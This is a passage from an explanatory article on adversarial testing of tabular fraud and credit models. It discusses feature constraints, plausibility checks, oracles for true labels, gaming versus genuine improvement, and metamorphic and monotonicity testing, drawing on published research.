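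Waiting also makes the account a day older, which lowers the score by another 0.05 points that the table leaves out. The thief has no control over `account_age_days`, but if the payment can be delayed, the rule that fixes it at 100 must change to "100 plus the number of days waited".

Melo and colleagues needed huge numbers of changed payments to train a more robust model. Recomputing every time window exactly was too slow, so they estimated the effect of a delay. For large groups, such as all of a merchant's payments in a month, they looked up the feature's average value at the new hour. For small groups, they trained models to predict the exact value, using payments shifted by anything from a minute to a week.

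Some of these estimates were poor. The researchers dropped the affected features from the fraud model after checking that it performed about as well without them. A tester can't do this with a model already in service, but a test usually involves far fewer records than training, so the tester may be able to recompute the features exactly from the payment history. Even with the estimates, allowing changes of time made the attacks take four times as long, and Melo and colleagues left out time changes when comparing most of their search methods.

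### Where the rules come from

The best source of rules for a computed feature such as `sum24` is the code that computes it. Other rules have to come from people who know the domain, or from the data. Of the studies Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 19 enforced relations explicitly. Researchers wrote the relations by hand in 14 of these and extracted them automatically in the other five.

Experts can leave out rules, which lets impossible records through, or write rules that are too strict. Ben-Tov and colleagues used four rules that two of them had drawn up in earlier work for a dataset of bank customers. One follows from logic, since a customer the bank had never contacted before cannot have a result from an earlier campaign. Another requires students to be single and no older than 35. This was true of 99.8% of the records, but a student can be married and 40, and a test that enforced the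 rule would exclude such customers.

#### Rules mined from data

Ben-Tov and colleagues used a program to find the rules as denial constraints. A denial constraint lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. For card payments, one might be that no two records have the same card number but different card networks. Because real data contains errors and rare cases, the program accepted rules with a violation rate of up to 1%. To check a changed record, it compared the record with those in the training data and looked for forbidden combinations.

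For speed, each condition could compare only the same feature in two records. The miner therefore could not directly produce a rule such as `sum24 ≥ amount`, which compares two features of one record.

They measured the quality of a set of rules in two ways. Completeness is the share of real test records that satisfy all the rules. To measure soundness, they took real records that satisfied the mined rules, altered each one so that it broke one of the four hand-written rules, and counted how often the mined rules noticed. They compared denial constraints with Valiant's algorithm, an older method of learning rules:

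| Rules for the bank data | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3,500,000 | 14.4% | 100% |

A check with low soundness lets impossible records through, which causes false alarms, and one with low completeness hides real weaknesses by rejecting records that could exist. The medium set is the best compromise, but it rejects almost 12% of real customers and misses a quarter of the corrupted records. The soundness figures are also based on only four hand-written rules, including the doubtful one about students.

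Ben-Tov and colleagues tested mined rules on real web pages. They took 11 phishing pages that a neural network had detected, searched for changed rows that would get past it, and then tried to edit the pages by hand to match. They managed this for up to about 55% of the pages. Adding the mined rules brought no improvement over changing as few features as possible. The miner had found crude relations, such as that a web address cannot contain more digits than characters, but it had missed subtle ones between the proportions of different kinds of links. Eleven pages are too few to settle the matter, though the result suggests treating mined rules as candidates for an expert to confirm.

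#### Generative models

A third approach uses no written rules. A generative model learns from real rows and produces new ones that resemble them, in the hope that the new rows will keep the same relations. Dyrmishi and colleagues count 13 studies that rely on such implicit methods, most of them using generative models. They also cite Stoian and colleagues, who reported that up to 99% of the rows from such models broke the rules of the domain.

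That is the worst case, not an average. It can happen because a model can learn that `sum24` tends to be high when `amount` is high and still get the total wrong by a few cents, which makes the record as impossible as a $600 error would. Researchers have since combined generators with a repair step that enforces linear rules. This helps, but someone still has to supply the rules.

Wherever the rules come from, the tester can check them against the original records. If real payments break a rule, either the rule is wrong or the data contains errors, and it is better to find out which before the search begins. This check cannot reveal missing rules. To look for those, the tester can take some of the successful evasions and try to write down, step by step, how the attacker would carry out each one.

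### Valid and plausible

A record can obey every rule and still look odd. A 19-year-old may really earn $400,000 a year, but a loan officer would probably want to see proof. Unlike validity, plausibility is a matter of degree and depends on who or what checks the record. In the payment example, staff look only at flagged payments, so an odd payment that scores 59 goes through. A tester who discarded it as implausible would hide a real weakness. When an officer reads loan applications before approval, it makes sense to report the plausible evasions separately.

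Researchers have paid much less attention to plausibility than to validity. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 11 of the 53 studies took it into account and another five acknowledged it but questioned whether it should be a strict requirement. The 11 used very different criteria, from rounding whole numbers to measuring the distance to the nearest real record.

A changed record may be implausible if features that normally agree no longer do. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, by Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), calls this agreement coherence. If an attack changes a patient's weight, it also has to recalculate the body mass index, which it can do with a formula. The attacker has no usable formula for some other features. In a dataset of intensive-care patients, for example, some features come from clinical scoring systems, and the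 dataset doesn't include all of the inputs to those systems.

Itzhakev and colleagues trained regression models on ordinary records to predict each of four dependent features from the rest of the record. After every change to a record, the attack replaces the old values of these features with the predictions. This keeps the record believable, but it may not be valid, because the predictions are only likely values. The method also assumes that the dependent features do not depend on one another.

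Itzhakev and colleagues propose using anomaly detection to judge the finished records. An ordinary detector learns what the data as a whole looks like and flags whatever does not fit. They instead train a separate detector for each class and check the changed record against the class that the model now predicts. For example, the thief's $300 payment comes from a new device and is the third in a day. It may look normal among frauds and among payments in general, but the model now classifies it as legitimate, and it may well stand out among legitimate payments.

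One of their detectors is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. It tends to reconstruct records badly if they are unlike those it was trained on. They call a record anomalous if its reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the average for its class. Some genuine records will also exceed that limit, so an anomalous record could still exist.

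The benchmark *TabAttackBench* takes a simpler approach and measures how far the attack has moved the record. Two of its measures are closeness to the original record and sparsity, the number of features changed. Lower values are supposed to mean a less noticeable attack. A third measure, deviation, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how features vary together:

√((x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ)

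Here x is the original record, x′ is the changed one, and V is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features moves together. If two features usually rise and fall together, a change to only one of them counts as larger than it would if they were unrelated.

The measures can disagree, as the $300 payment shows. Suppose that `amount` has a standard deviation of 300 and `sum24` one of 500, and that the correlation between them is 0.8. Looking at these two features alone:

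| Measure | `sum24` recomputed to 800 | `sum24` left at 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed | 2 | 1 |
| Straight-line distance, in standard deviations | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The faulty row scores better on sparsity and closeness because it leaves `sum24` unchanged, but the correct row has the lower Mahalanobis distance. With two features and a 5% significance level, the benchmark's method would treat any distance above about 2.4 as an outlier, so it would flag only the faulty row. This works only because the two features are strongly correlated in this example. With a correlation of 0.3, both rows would have a distance of about 2.1, and neither would be flagged. Checking the equation for `sum24` catches the faulty row whatever the correlation.

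## Deciding which prediction would be correct

When the thief switches to the victim's phone, the payment is still theft, so the tester knows it should stay flagged. Other changes are harder to judge. If a loan applicant pays off half of a card debt and the model then approves the loan, the model may have made a mistake, or the applicant may really have become a safer borrower. The tester can't judge the model's answer without knowing the correct prediction for the changed record. Whatever the tester uses to determine that prediction is called the oracle.

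### Four outcomes and two failures

Start with a record that the model classifies correctly and change it. Either the true label changes or it doesn't, and the same goes for the prediction:

| | Prediction changes | Prediction stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| True label stays the same | **Excess sensitivity.** The thief pays from the victim's phone, and the payment goes through | Correct. The thief cuts the amount to $800, and the bank still flags the payment |
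| True label changes | Correct. An applicant loses their job, and the model now refuses the loan | **Excess invariance.** An applicant loses their job, and the model still approves the loan |

The bottom left cell is certain to be correct only when there are two classes. With three or more, the prediction could change from one wrong class to another.

The names of the two failures come from work on images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write f for the model and O for an oracle that gives every input its true label, or the mark ⊥ if the input has no sensible label. They start from an input x that the model gets right and look for a changed input x\* within a distance ε:

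| | Sensitivity | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | f(x\*) ≠ f(x) | f(x\*) = f(x) |
| True label | Assumed to stay the same | O(x\*) ≠ O(x), and O(x\*) ≠ ⊥ |
| Size of the change | ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε | ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε |

The sensitivity column assumes that a change smaller than ε cannot alter the true label, so it does not use the oracle. In the invariance column, the distance limit instead prevents a tester from replacing a handwritten 8 with any ordinary 3 that the model misclassifies as an 8 and calling this an attack.

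Researchers have not agreed on which of the four outcomes count as successful attacks. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the published definitions by what they compare the new prediction with: the old prediction, the old true label or the new true label. If the model was right about the original record and there are two classes, the first two comparisons always give the same result, but the last can differ:

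| Outcome | Compared with the old prediction or old label | Compared with the new true label |
|---|---|---|
| Thief uses the victim's phone, payment goes through | Attack | Attack |
| Thief cuts the amount to $800, still flagged | No attack | No attack |
| Applicant loses job, loan refused | Attack | No attack |
| Applicant loses job, loan approved | No attack | Attack |

The comparisons all agree when the permitted changes cannot alter the true label. When the changes can alter it, comparing with the old answer would make even a model that was right about every possible record appear vulnerable, because a search could find changes that rightly alter its prediction. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with the new true label. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that nobody usually has labels for changed inputs, so it uses the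 old true label instead.

### Why distance cannot replace the oracle

A tester with a good enough distance would not need the oracle, because they could keep every change below the size that alters the true label. Tramèr and colleagues show why such a distance is hard to find. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all the inputs that share its label than to any input with a different one. They prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

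Someone with an aligned distance for payments can classify a new payment by measuring how far it is from one known fraud and one known legitimate payment. Alignment guarantees that the new payment is closer to the one with the same label, so two labelled examples are enough to classify every payment correctly. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two payments to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

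This definition of alignment is very demanding because it covers all pairs of inputs, however far apart. The result does not rule out a distance that is reliable for small changes to a particular record. But a misaligned distance forces a compromise. For example, distance could be measured by the number of columns that change. Losing a job changes one column of a loan application, while moving house might change three without affecting the applicant's ability to repay. A model that ignores every change of up to three columns will correctly ignore the move, but it will also ignore the lost job. If the model is to respond to the lost job, the limit must be set below one column, and then nothing prevents the model from also responding to the move.

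Unlike images, a legitimate payment and a fraudulent one can have identical records. For example, an account's owner and a thief could each make a $900 payment from a new device, with the same totals and account age. Any distance computed from these columns would be zero, so none can be aligned, and no oracle given only the row can tell the payments apart.

#### A certified model that ignored real changes

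In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used a model that read handwritten digits to show the effect of a distance limit that is too generous. The model was mathematically guaranteed to stay correct on 87% of the test images even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Correct" meant matching the image's original label, even after the pixels changed.

They then looked for changes within that limit that would make people read a different digit. Their program took an image and found a similar image of another digit. It rotated, shifted or resized the second image to fit the first, then moved the first image's pixels towards the second's as far as the limit allowed. The program produced 100 images this way, and one of the researchers edited another 50 by hand. Forty people labelled samples of the images, and a new label counted if at least 70% of those who saw the image agreed on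 it. By this standard, 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones had become a different digit.

The model kept the original answer on 96% of the automatically generated images, in line with its guarantee. It agreed with people on only about 60% of those images and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was valid, but keeping the original answer was often wrong because many of the images no longer showed the original digit.

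Defences made this failure worse. On the automatically generated images that had changed people's answers, an ordinary network gave the new label 51% of the time, while the five defended models in the same comparison did so between 8% and 27% of the time. These are old results on a simple image task, but the mechanism does not depend on images. If a lender trains a model to ignore any change in card use of up to 40 percentage points, the model will also ignore a real doubling of an applicant's debt from 40% of the limit to 80%.

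### One record, three explanations

Card use also shows why the row alone may not determine the right answer. Lenders often look at utilisation, the card balance divided by the credit limit. An applicant who owes $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit has a utilisation of 80%. The applicant can bring this down to 40% in several ways:

| What happened | Balance in the record | Limit in the record | Utilisation | Amount really owed |
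|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant repaid $2,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | 40% | $2,000 |
| The card company raised the limit | $4,000 | $10,000 | 40% | $4,000 |
| The applicant entered a false balance | $2,000 | $5,000 | 40% | $4,000 |

The repayment is an improvement if it makes the applicant more likely to repay the new loan. The higher limit is also a real change, but if it doesn't improve the applicant's ability to repay, using it to get the loan is gaming. The false balance changes only the record.

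A model that reads utilisation alone receives the same number in all three cases. A model that reads the balance and the limit separately can distinguish the higher limit from the repayment, but it can't distinguish a false balance from a real repayment. The tester therefore has to record the event each change is supposed to represent as well as the new values.

#### Real changes that don't affect the outcome

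Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement and gaming by cause and effect. For a person with features x who changes them to x\*, the improvement is

I = E[Y if the features were set to x\* | X = x] − E[Y | X = x]

where Y is the outcome, such as whether the person repays. E stands for the expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is simply its probability. The first term asks what would happen to this same person after the change, which is different from asking how other people with features x\* have done. If I is positive, the change is an improvement. If the prediction gets better and the outcome doesn't, it is gaming.

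Their example is a software company that counts applicants' contributions to open-source projects, where programmers publish and share their code. Writing more of this code may make someone a better engineer. Or better engineers may write more of it, in which case contributing more just to get hired adds nothing to an applicant's skill. Past applications could show the same correlation either way.

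The correct label depends on how the applicant changed the record, not just on which columns changed. Miller and colleagues show that treating every change to a non-causal column as gaming can be wrong. For example, the score on a coding test doesn't cause skill, but if learning to program is the easiest way to raise the score, a model that uses only the score still encourages improvement.

Piggybacking on someone else's good credit is a real example of gaming that doesn't require anyone to falsify anything. In the United States, a cardholder can add someone else to the account as an authorised user, which *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) defines as someone who may use the account without being legally liable for the charges. The account can then appear in that person's credit history. The personal-finance site Money describes a study in which this raised young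 borrowers' scores by 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the account. The researchers concluded that the borrowed histories inflated scores relative to the borrowers' true credit quality.

#### False records

Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, treat false records as a separate problem because a false entry doesn't affect later events in the real world. They study Medicare Advantage, a US programme in which the government pays private insurers more for sicker members. An insurer can change its members' health by treating them, or it can exaggerate their diagnoses. An invented diagnosis, unlike a real illness, doesn't lead to medical costs.

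A false entry doesn't change an applicant's real finances, but the decision to falsify can still indicate a higher risk of missed payments. Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found that significantly more mortgage borrowers reported assets just above round numbers than just below them, a sign that some had exaggerated. Borrowers above these thresholds were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, compared with an average delinquency rate of 20%. The difference was more than 40 points when nobody had verified the assets. A tester who corrects the false figure and then assumes the applicant will repay at the same rate as honest applicants may therefore be too optimistic.

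Whether a changed record is likely to be false also depends on what the lender checks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, analyse this with a mathematical model of an applicant who needs a better score. The applicant can raise their income or earn a credential, or fake their income or their self-reported assets. Faking is cheap, but being caught costs 2 units compared with getting away with it, so the expected cost of a fake is its price plus twice the chance of detection:

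| How the applicant raises the score | Cost if the lender catches 5% of fakes | Cost if it catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake income | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 |

The applicant fakes the assets when the lender makes few checks, but earns the credential when it makes more. The numbers are invented, and real applicants may not know the odds of being caught. Still, the example shows that a tester can't label a column as "fakeable" without knowing how the lender verifies it.

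### Predicting the outcome after a change

To label a changed loan application, the tester has to predict how the change would affect repayment, and different assumptions can give opposite answers. Suppose that 80% of past applicants with 80% utilisation repaid their loans, compared with 92% of those with 40% utilisation. Suppose also that the lender needs at least an 85% chance of repayment to make a loan worthwhile. The applicant from the earlier example then gets these chances:

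| Assumption | After repaying $2,000 | After the limit increase |
|---|---|---|
| Changing features never affects the outcome | 80%, refuse | 80%, refuse |
| The past repayment rate at the new utilisation applies | 92%, approve | 92%, approve |
| Only the balance affects repayment | 86%, approve | 80%, refuse |

The assumption in the first row, that every change is gaming, was standard in early research on strategic classification, the study of how people adapt to the models used to judge them.

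Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) adopt the second assumption in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*. They compare two error measures, one scoring the new prediction against the old label and the other against a new label. Because the new labels don't exist before a model is in use, they assume that the relation between features and outcomes in the original data still holds after people change their features. This avoids having to decide in advance which features are causal. But in the utilisation example, it means attributing the full difference between the two groups of past applicants to the higher limit. Some of that difference may exist because people with low utilisation also tend to have steadier jobs or more savings, which a higher limit does not provide.

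*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) handles this by separating causal features, features that are only correlated with the outcome, and causes that the model cannot observe. The new label depends on the new values of the causal features and on the unobserved causes, which don't change. In the third row of the table, the balance is causal and the limit is only correlated. Because the applicant's job and savings haven't changed, the repayment raises the chance to 86% and not to the full 92%. The 86% is made up, and a real lender would have to estimate it. Horowitz and Rosenfeld warn that the changed records may fall in areas that the original data barely covers.

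More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Miller and colleagues prove that any reliable method for designing models that encourage improvement could also be used to discover causes. For example, if card limit and repayment are related, the method could be used to look for a model that improves repayment when people can change only their limit. If the limit affects repayment, such a model exists under fairly mild assumptions, and if it doesn't, the method must report failure. Repeating this for every related pair would reveal which way cause and effect run, which observational data alone cannot generally reveal. Experiments sometimes can. A card company could raise the limits of randomly chosen customers and compare their later loan repayment with that of other customers.

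### The dispute over preserving the true label

Most definitions of an attack require the true label to stay the same. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) counts a changed prediction only if a reference classifier puts the original and changed inputs in the same class. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) allows the attacker to move only in directions that leave the true label unchanged, so any large change in the output must come from the model's sensitivity. This condition is easy to enforce in the paper's theoretical setup, where a known formula defines the label.

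For tabular data, Kireev and colleagues reject the requirement as "counterproductive". In their view, an attack is a valid threat if the attacker can make the change, afford it and get the decision they want, whether or not the correct label changes. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), the attacker similarly tries to flip the predicted label within constraints, for example from refusal to approval of a loan.

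The two approaches measure different things. With the label preserved, the tester counts the model's mistakes. Under Kireev and colleagues' definition, the tester counts the opportunities to obtain a decision at an acceptable cost. For the thief with the victim's phone, the counts agree, but for loans they can differ:

| Case | Mistake by the model? | Affordable way to get the decision? |
|---|---|---|
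| Thief pays from the victim's phone, payment goes through | Yes | Yes |
| Honest applicant repays $2,000, becomes a good risk and gets the loan | No | Yes |
| Applicant games utilisation with a higher limit, remains a bad risk and gets the loan | Yes | Yes |
| Applicant loses their job, and the model still approves the loan | Yes | No, because the decision did not change |

The second row shows the weak point in Kireev and colleagues' position. The lender has gained a good customer, so it has nothing to defend against. Treating the approval as an attack and training the model to resist it would teach the model to ignore repaid debt. The last row shows another gap, since counting flipped decisions cannot detect excess invariance.

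Their objection does hold against careless use of the label requirement. A fraudster who plans to borrow $20,000 and disappear might first repay $2,000 of card debt to get approved. A tester who derives the label from the columns, assuming that repayment always makes applicants safer, would mark the label as changed and discard the case. But this ignores the fraudster's plan. The applicant was never going to repay the new loan, so the true label is still "will not repay" and the attack is real.

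A tester can avoid most of the dispute by stating the attacker's intention in the threat model and assigning labels accordingly. If the intention is unknown, it makes sense to report both the number of evasions within the attacker's means, which shows how easily people can influence the decision, and the number with a confirmed wrong decision, which shows how often the model fails.

Few researchers check whether the changed records keep their true labels. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only 6 of the 53 studies they reviewed considered the question. One more, by Kireev and colleagues, acknowledged it but argued against requiring labels to be preserved. The six mostly used indirect safeguards. Three avoided changing features closely tied to the behaviour of a class, one preserved the statistical correlation between features and the target, one kept each feature within the range seen for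 its class, and one argued that small changes would preserve the meaning of network traffic.

Such safeguards can be weak. In the payment model, legitimate and fraudulent payments might both range from $1 to $5,000 and come from both new and known devices. A check of each feature's range would then allow almost any change without showing which label is correct.

### Where the correct answer can come from

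For many fraud tests, the attacker's intent is the simplest oracle. A thief has no right to the money in an account, so every payment the thief makes from it is fraud, whatever the amount, time or device. The tester can therefore label a million changed payments without examining each one. This labeling is reliable only if the attack still achieves its harmful purpose. A program that steals passwords may stop working after enough changes to its code, and then it is no longer clear that it should count as malicious. The starting label must also be correct. If the original "fraud" was really the owner buying something from a new phone, every changed version is mislabeled too.

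Expert panels suit cases where people's judgement defines the correct answer. A digit is an 8 if people read it as an 8, and in Tramèr and colleagues' study all the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unchanged images. Loan officers, however, are predicting what a borrower will do, so they could all agree and still be wrong. They can still identify a changed application that clearly should get a different decision, especially if the tester explains the scenario behind the change and hides the model's prediction. But a panel cannot settle a case that depends on facts missing from the file, such as whether the stated balance is true.

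Outcome data shows what happened to real loans and payments, but a record changed for a test has no outcome. The tester has to use outcomes from similar real cases, which again raises the question of how those cases came to have their values. Refused loans also have no repayment history, so the data may be scarcest for the applicants an attack would start from.

With additional assumptions, outcome data can reveal how common false records are. Zapzalka and colleagues compare reported data with data from a setting where nobody had a reason to lie. Suppose that in the honest data a certain illness adds an average of $1,000 to a patient's yearly costs. For one insurer, patients reported as having the illness cost only $800 more than comparable patients reported as not having it. If the illness has the same effect on everyone, the estimated share of false reports is

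(1,000 − 800) / 1,000 = 20%

The general formula allows the effect to vary between groups of patients. It requires that the illness affect costs in the same way in both datasets and that the analyst has accounted for other factors that influence both illness and cost. Even when these assumptions hold, the formula gives only a rate for the insurer and doesn't identify which patients have false diagnoses.

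Testers can use causal assumptions to label records that have never occurred, which they can't do with outcome data alone. These assumptions are also the easiest to get wrong without noticing. The tester should write them down, for example "the balance affects repayment but the limit does not", and check whether the results change under a reasonable alternative. If an evasion counts as a model error under one assumption and a correct decision under another, more testing of the model won't settle which it is, because the answer depends on facts about borrowers.

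| Oracle | Works well for | Cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Theft and other attacks with a fixed purpose | Wrong starting labels, or changes that defeat the attack's purpose |
| Expert panel | Labels that depend on human judgement | Facts missing from the file, or outcomes that experts predict badly |
| Outcome data | Changes resembling real cases with known results | What would have happened to this person after the change |
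| Causal assumptions | Changes that have not happened before | Whether the assumptions themselves are true |

### Recording undecidable cases

When none of these oracles gives a reliable answer, the tester should record the correct prediction as "undecidable" instead of copying the original label. Tramèr and colleagues' symbol ⊥ is a useful precedent, although it marks inputs that have no proper label, such as an unreadable scribble. A loan applicant will either repay or not, but the tester doesn't know which. Keeping the two cases separate helps because more information could show whether the applicant will repay, but it wouldn't give the scribble a proper label.

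A test log for some of the examples above might look like this:

| Changed record | What supposedly happened | Oracle | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from a known device | The thief used the victim's phone | Intent | Flag |
| Utilisation of 40% | The card company raised the limit | Assumption that the limit doesn't affect repayment | Refuse |
| Utilisation of 40% | Unknown | None | Undecidable: find out how the balance or limit changed |

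The tester should fill in the last column before looking at the model's prediction. Otherwise, the tester can easily explain away an evasion as a case where the label might have changed.

The results also have to include undecidable cases. Suppose a tester attacks 200 records. The attack produces 40 confirmed wrong decisions and 30 changed decisions where the correct answer is undecidable, and it fails on the other 130. The attack success rate is then between 40/200 = 20% and 70/200 = 35%, depending on how many of the undecidable cases are errors. Dropping those 30 records would give a single figure of 40/170, or about 24%, but this assumes that the undecidable cases resemble the rest. They may not, because even a good model changes its prediction when the true label changes, so a search for changed predictions will tend to find such records.

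If the range is too wide to be useful, the tester can search the 30 records again, excluding the disputed kind of change. Some records may have another evasion with a clear label. For others, the tester may still be able to check a rule about how the prediction should respond, even without knowing whether the applicant would repay. One such rule is that a higher balance alone should not make approval more likely.

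## Writing expected changes as rules that can be checked

An expected-change rule specifies in advance how a prediction may respond to a given kind of change. For example, a rule might require that a higher card balance not make loan approval more likely. To check this, the tester scores an application, raises the balance, scores it again and compares the results. The comparison can reveal a fault even if nobody knows which decision is correct. Because the rule is set in advance, a program can make thousands of these comparisons.

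### Comparing two answers

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose output is hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. It reports a distance of 34 from point c to point a, by way of d and b. In a large network, nobody could easily tell whether a shorter route exists. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from a to c must also be 34, and the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. Running the program on these other pairs of points exposes a bug in it.

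The method suits machine learning because people build these systems to answer questions whose answers they don't already have (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019, *Machine Learning Testing*). Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) wrote 11 relations for classifiers in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*. To check each relation, a tester changes the training data, retrains the model and compares the predictions, which tests the software that builds models. For example, reordering the columns of every record should not change any prediction.

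Xie and colleagues separated relations that any correct program must satisfy from those that users merely expect. Whether a relation must hold can depend on the algorithm. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training records closest to a new record and predicts their most common class. Suppose three of the seven closest records belong to class A, two to B and two to C, so the prediction is A. If the tester deletes class C from the training data, the next two closest records replace the two from C. If both belong to B, then B has four records to A's three, and the prediction changes to B. The program has worked correctly, although many users would not expect deleting class C to matter.

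The same relation must hold in any correct program for naive Bayes, a classifier that calculates a probability for each class. The relation failed in Weka, a popular machine-learning package, because Weka rounded the feature values. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, explains that a broken necessary relation points to a fault in the program, while a broken expected relation shows that the algorithm doesn't do what the user wants.

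Passing these tests is weak evidence that a program is correct. The relations caught 19 of the 24 faults that Xie and colleagues tested them on. *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers* (Saha and Kanewala, 2019) reports that the same relations caught only 105 of 709 artificial faults in Weka's nearest-neighbour code, or 14.8%. Saha and Kanewala think the earlier faults were too narrow a selection to represent the mistakes programmers make.

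Almost all rules about payments and loans are expected but not guaranteed to hold, because they come from knowledge of thieves and borrowers, not from the mathematics of the algorithm. When a model breaks one, the model, the data or the rule itself may be wrong.

### Three types of rule

Each rule combines a way of changing a record with a condition on the classifier's predictions for the original and changed records. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) treats these as separate parts of a test, so testers can easily reuse one change with several conditions. The changed record must also be valid.

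In the table, f is the predicted risk that a borrower will not repay, F is the decision, x is the original record and x\* is the changed one. The tolerance ε prevents trivial differences, such as rounding errors, from counting as violations.

| Rule type | Condition | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Must not change | f(x\*) and f(x) differ by at most ε | The application gets a different reference number |
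| Must not move in a given direction | f(x\*) ≥ f(x) − ε, if the risk must not fall | The applicant owes another $1,000 on a card |
| Must change | F(x\*) ≠ F(x) | An approved applicant loses their job and has no other means of repaying |

The first two types correspond to the invariance and directional tests in CheckList, a method for testing language models that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). They used it on models that classify text as positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should not affect the result, but it changed the prediction of Google's model in 20.8% of the tests. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make the result more positive. With a tolerance of 0.1, Google's model failed 34.6% of these tests and Microsoft's failed 0.8%. Neither kind of test needs labelled data, so a bank could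 run both kinds on payments that nobody has investigated.

A must-change rule does need the correct answer. CheckList's closest equivalent is the minimum functionality test, a small set of simple cases with known answers. One set contains sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", where the last few words should stop a model from labeling the sentence negative. The commercial models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon each got at least 90% of this set wrong.

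*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to existing test data. Experts make small edits to a test case, usually so that its true label changes, without looking at any model's predictions. A model passes the resulting contrast set only if it gets every case right. Under this strict standard, a model that classified 90% of loan records correctly, with independent errors, would pass only about 66% (0.9⁴) of sets of four. On the ten language datasets edited this way, models performed up to 25% worse than on the original test data.

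Without must-change rules, a useless model that gives every application the same risk can get a perfect result. Its prediction never changes, so it satisfies every invariance and directional rule. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* gives a similar reason for using both kinds of edit on language models: if the correct answer never changes, the test can't detect a model that repeats a memorised result after a condition changes.

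### Monotonicity

The most common directional rule is monotonicity. It requires that raising one feature, with everything else unchanged, never moves the prediction in the wrong direction. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, define it for a model M and a feature i. For any two records x and x′:

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other feature j, then M(x) ≤ M(x′)

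They call this weak monotonicity. Strong monotonicity drops the condition on the other features. Under the strong version, a person with a higher income would always get at least as large a loan as a person with a lower income, whatever their debts, which few lenders would want.

A larger payment also raises `sum24`, so the payment model needs a monotonicity rule that lets several features rise together while the rest stay fixed. Sharma and Wehrheim call this group monotonicity.

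A model can break the rule even if its training data does not. Sharma and Wehrheim give an example with five past loans, in which a longer current contract never goes with a smaller loan. A decision tree fits all five. But for someone with an income of $30,000, it predicts a "high" loan if the contract length is 9 and a "medium" one if it is 10. No past applicant resembled this one, and nothing in the training required the tree to follow the rule in such cases.

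#### Searching for violations

The simplest way to look for violations is to draw random pairs of records that differ only in the chosen features. This works on any black-box model, but it can easily miss rare violations. Sharma and Wehrheim also use a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. Their method works as follows:

1. Query the model on many records and train a decision tree to imitate its answers.
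2. Translate the tree into logical conditions, and add the condition that a pair of records breaks the rule.
3. Ask the solver for such pairs.
4. Try the pairs on the real model. If none breaks the rule there, add the model's answers to the tree's training data and repeat.

Ordinary random testing found violations in 42 of 90 models, which were built with nine learning algorithms on ten datasets. A version that spread its pairs more evenly found them in 58, and the solver method found them in 68. All of these violations were real, because every method checked its pairs on the model itself. But a search that finds no violations doesn't prove that the model has none. The solver searches only an imitation of the model, and in nine models it missed violations that random testing found.

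#### Building the rule into the model

A developer can also build a model that cannot break the rule. In a linear model, the weight only needs to have the right sign. Tree ensembles need restrictions during training. According to *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025), the XGBoost and LightGBM libraries reject splits that would move the prediction in the wrong direction and keep the values at the ends of the branches within bounds. The CatBoost library adjusts those values in every round of training.

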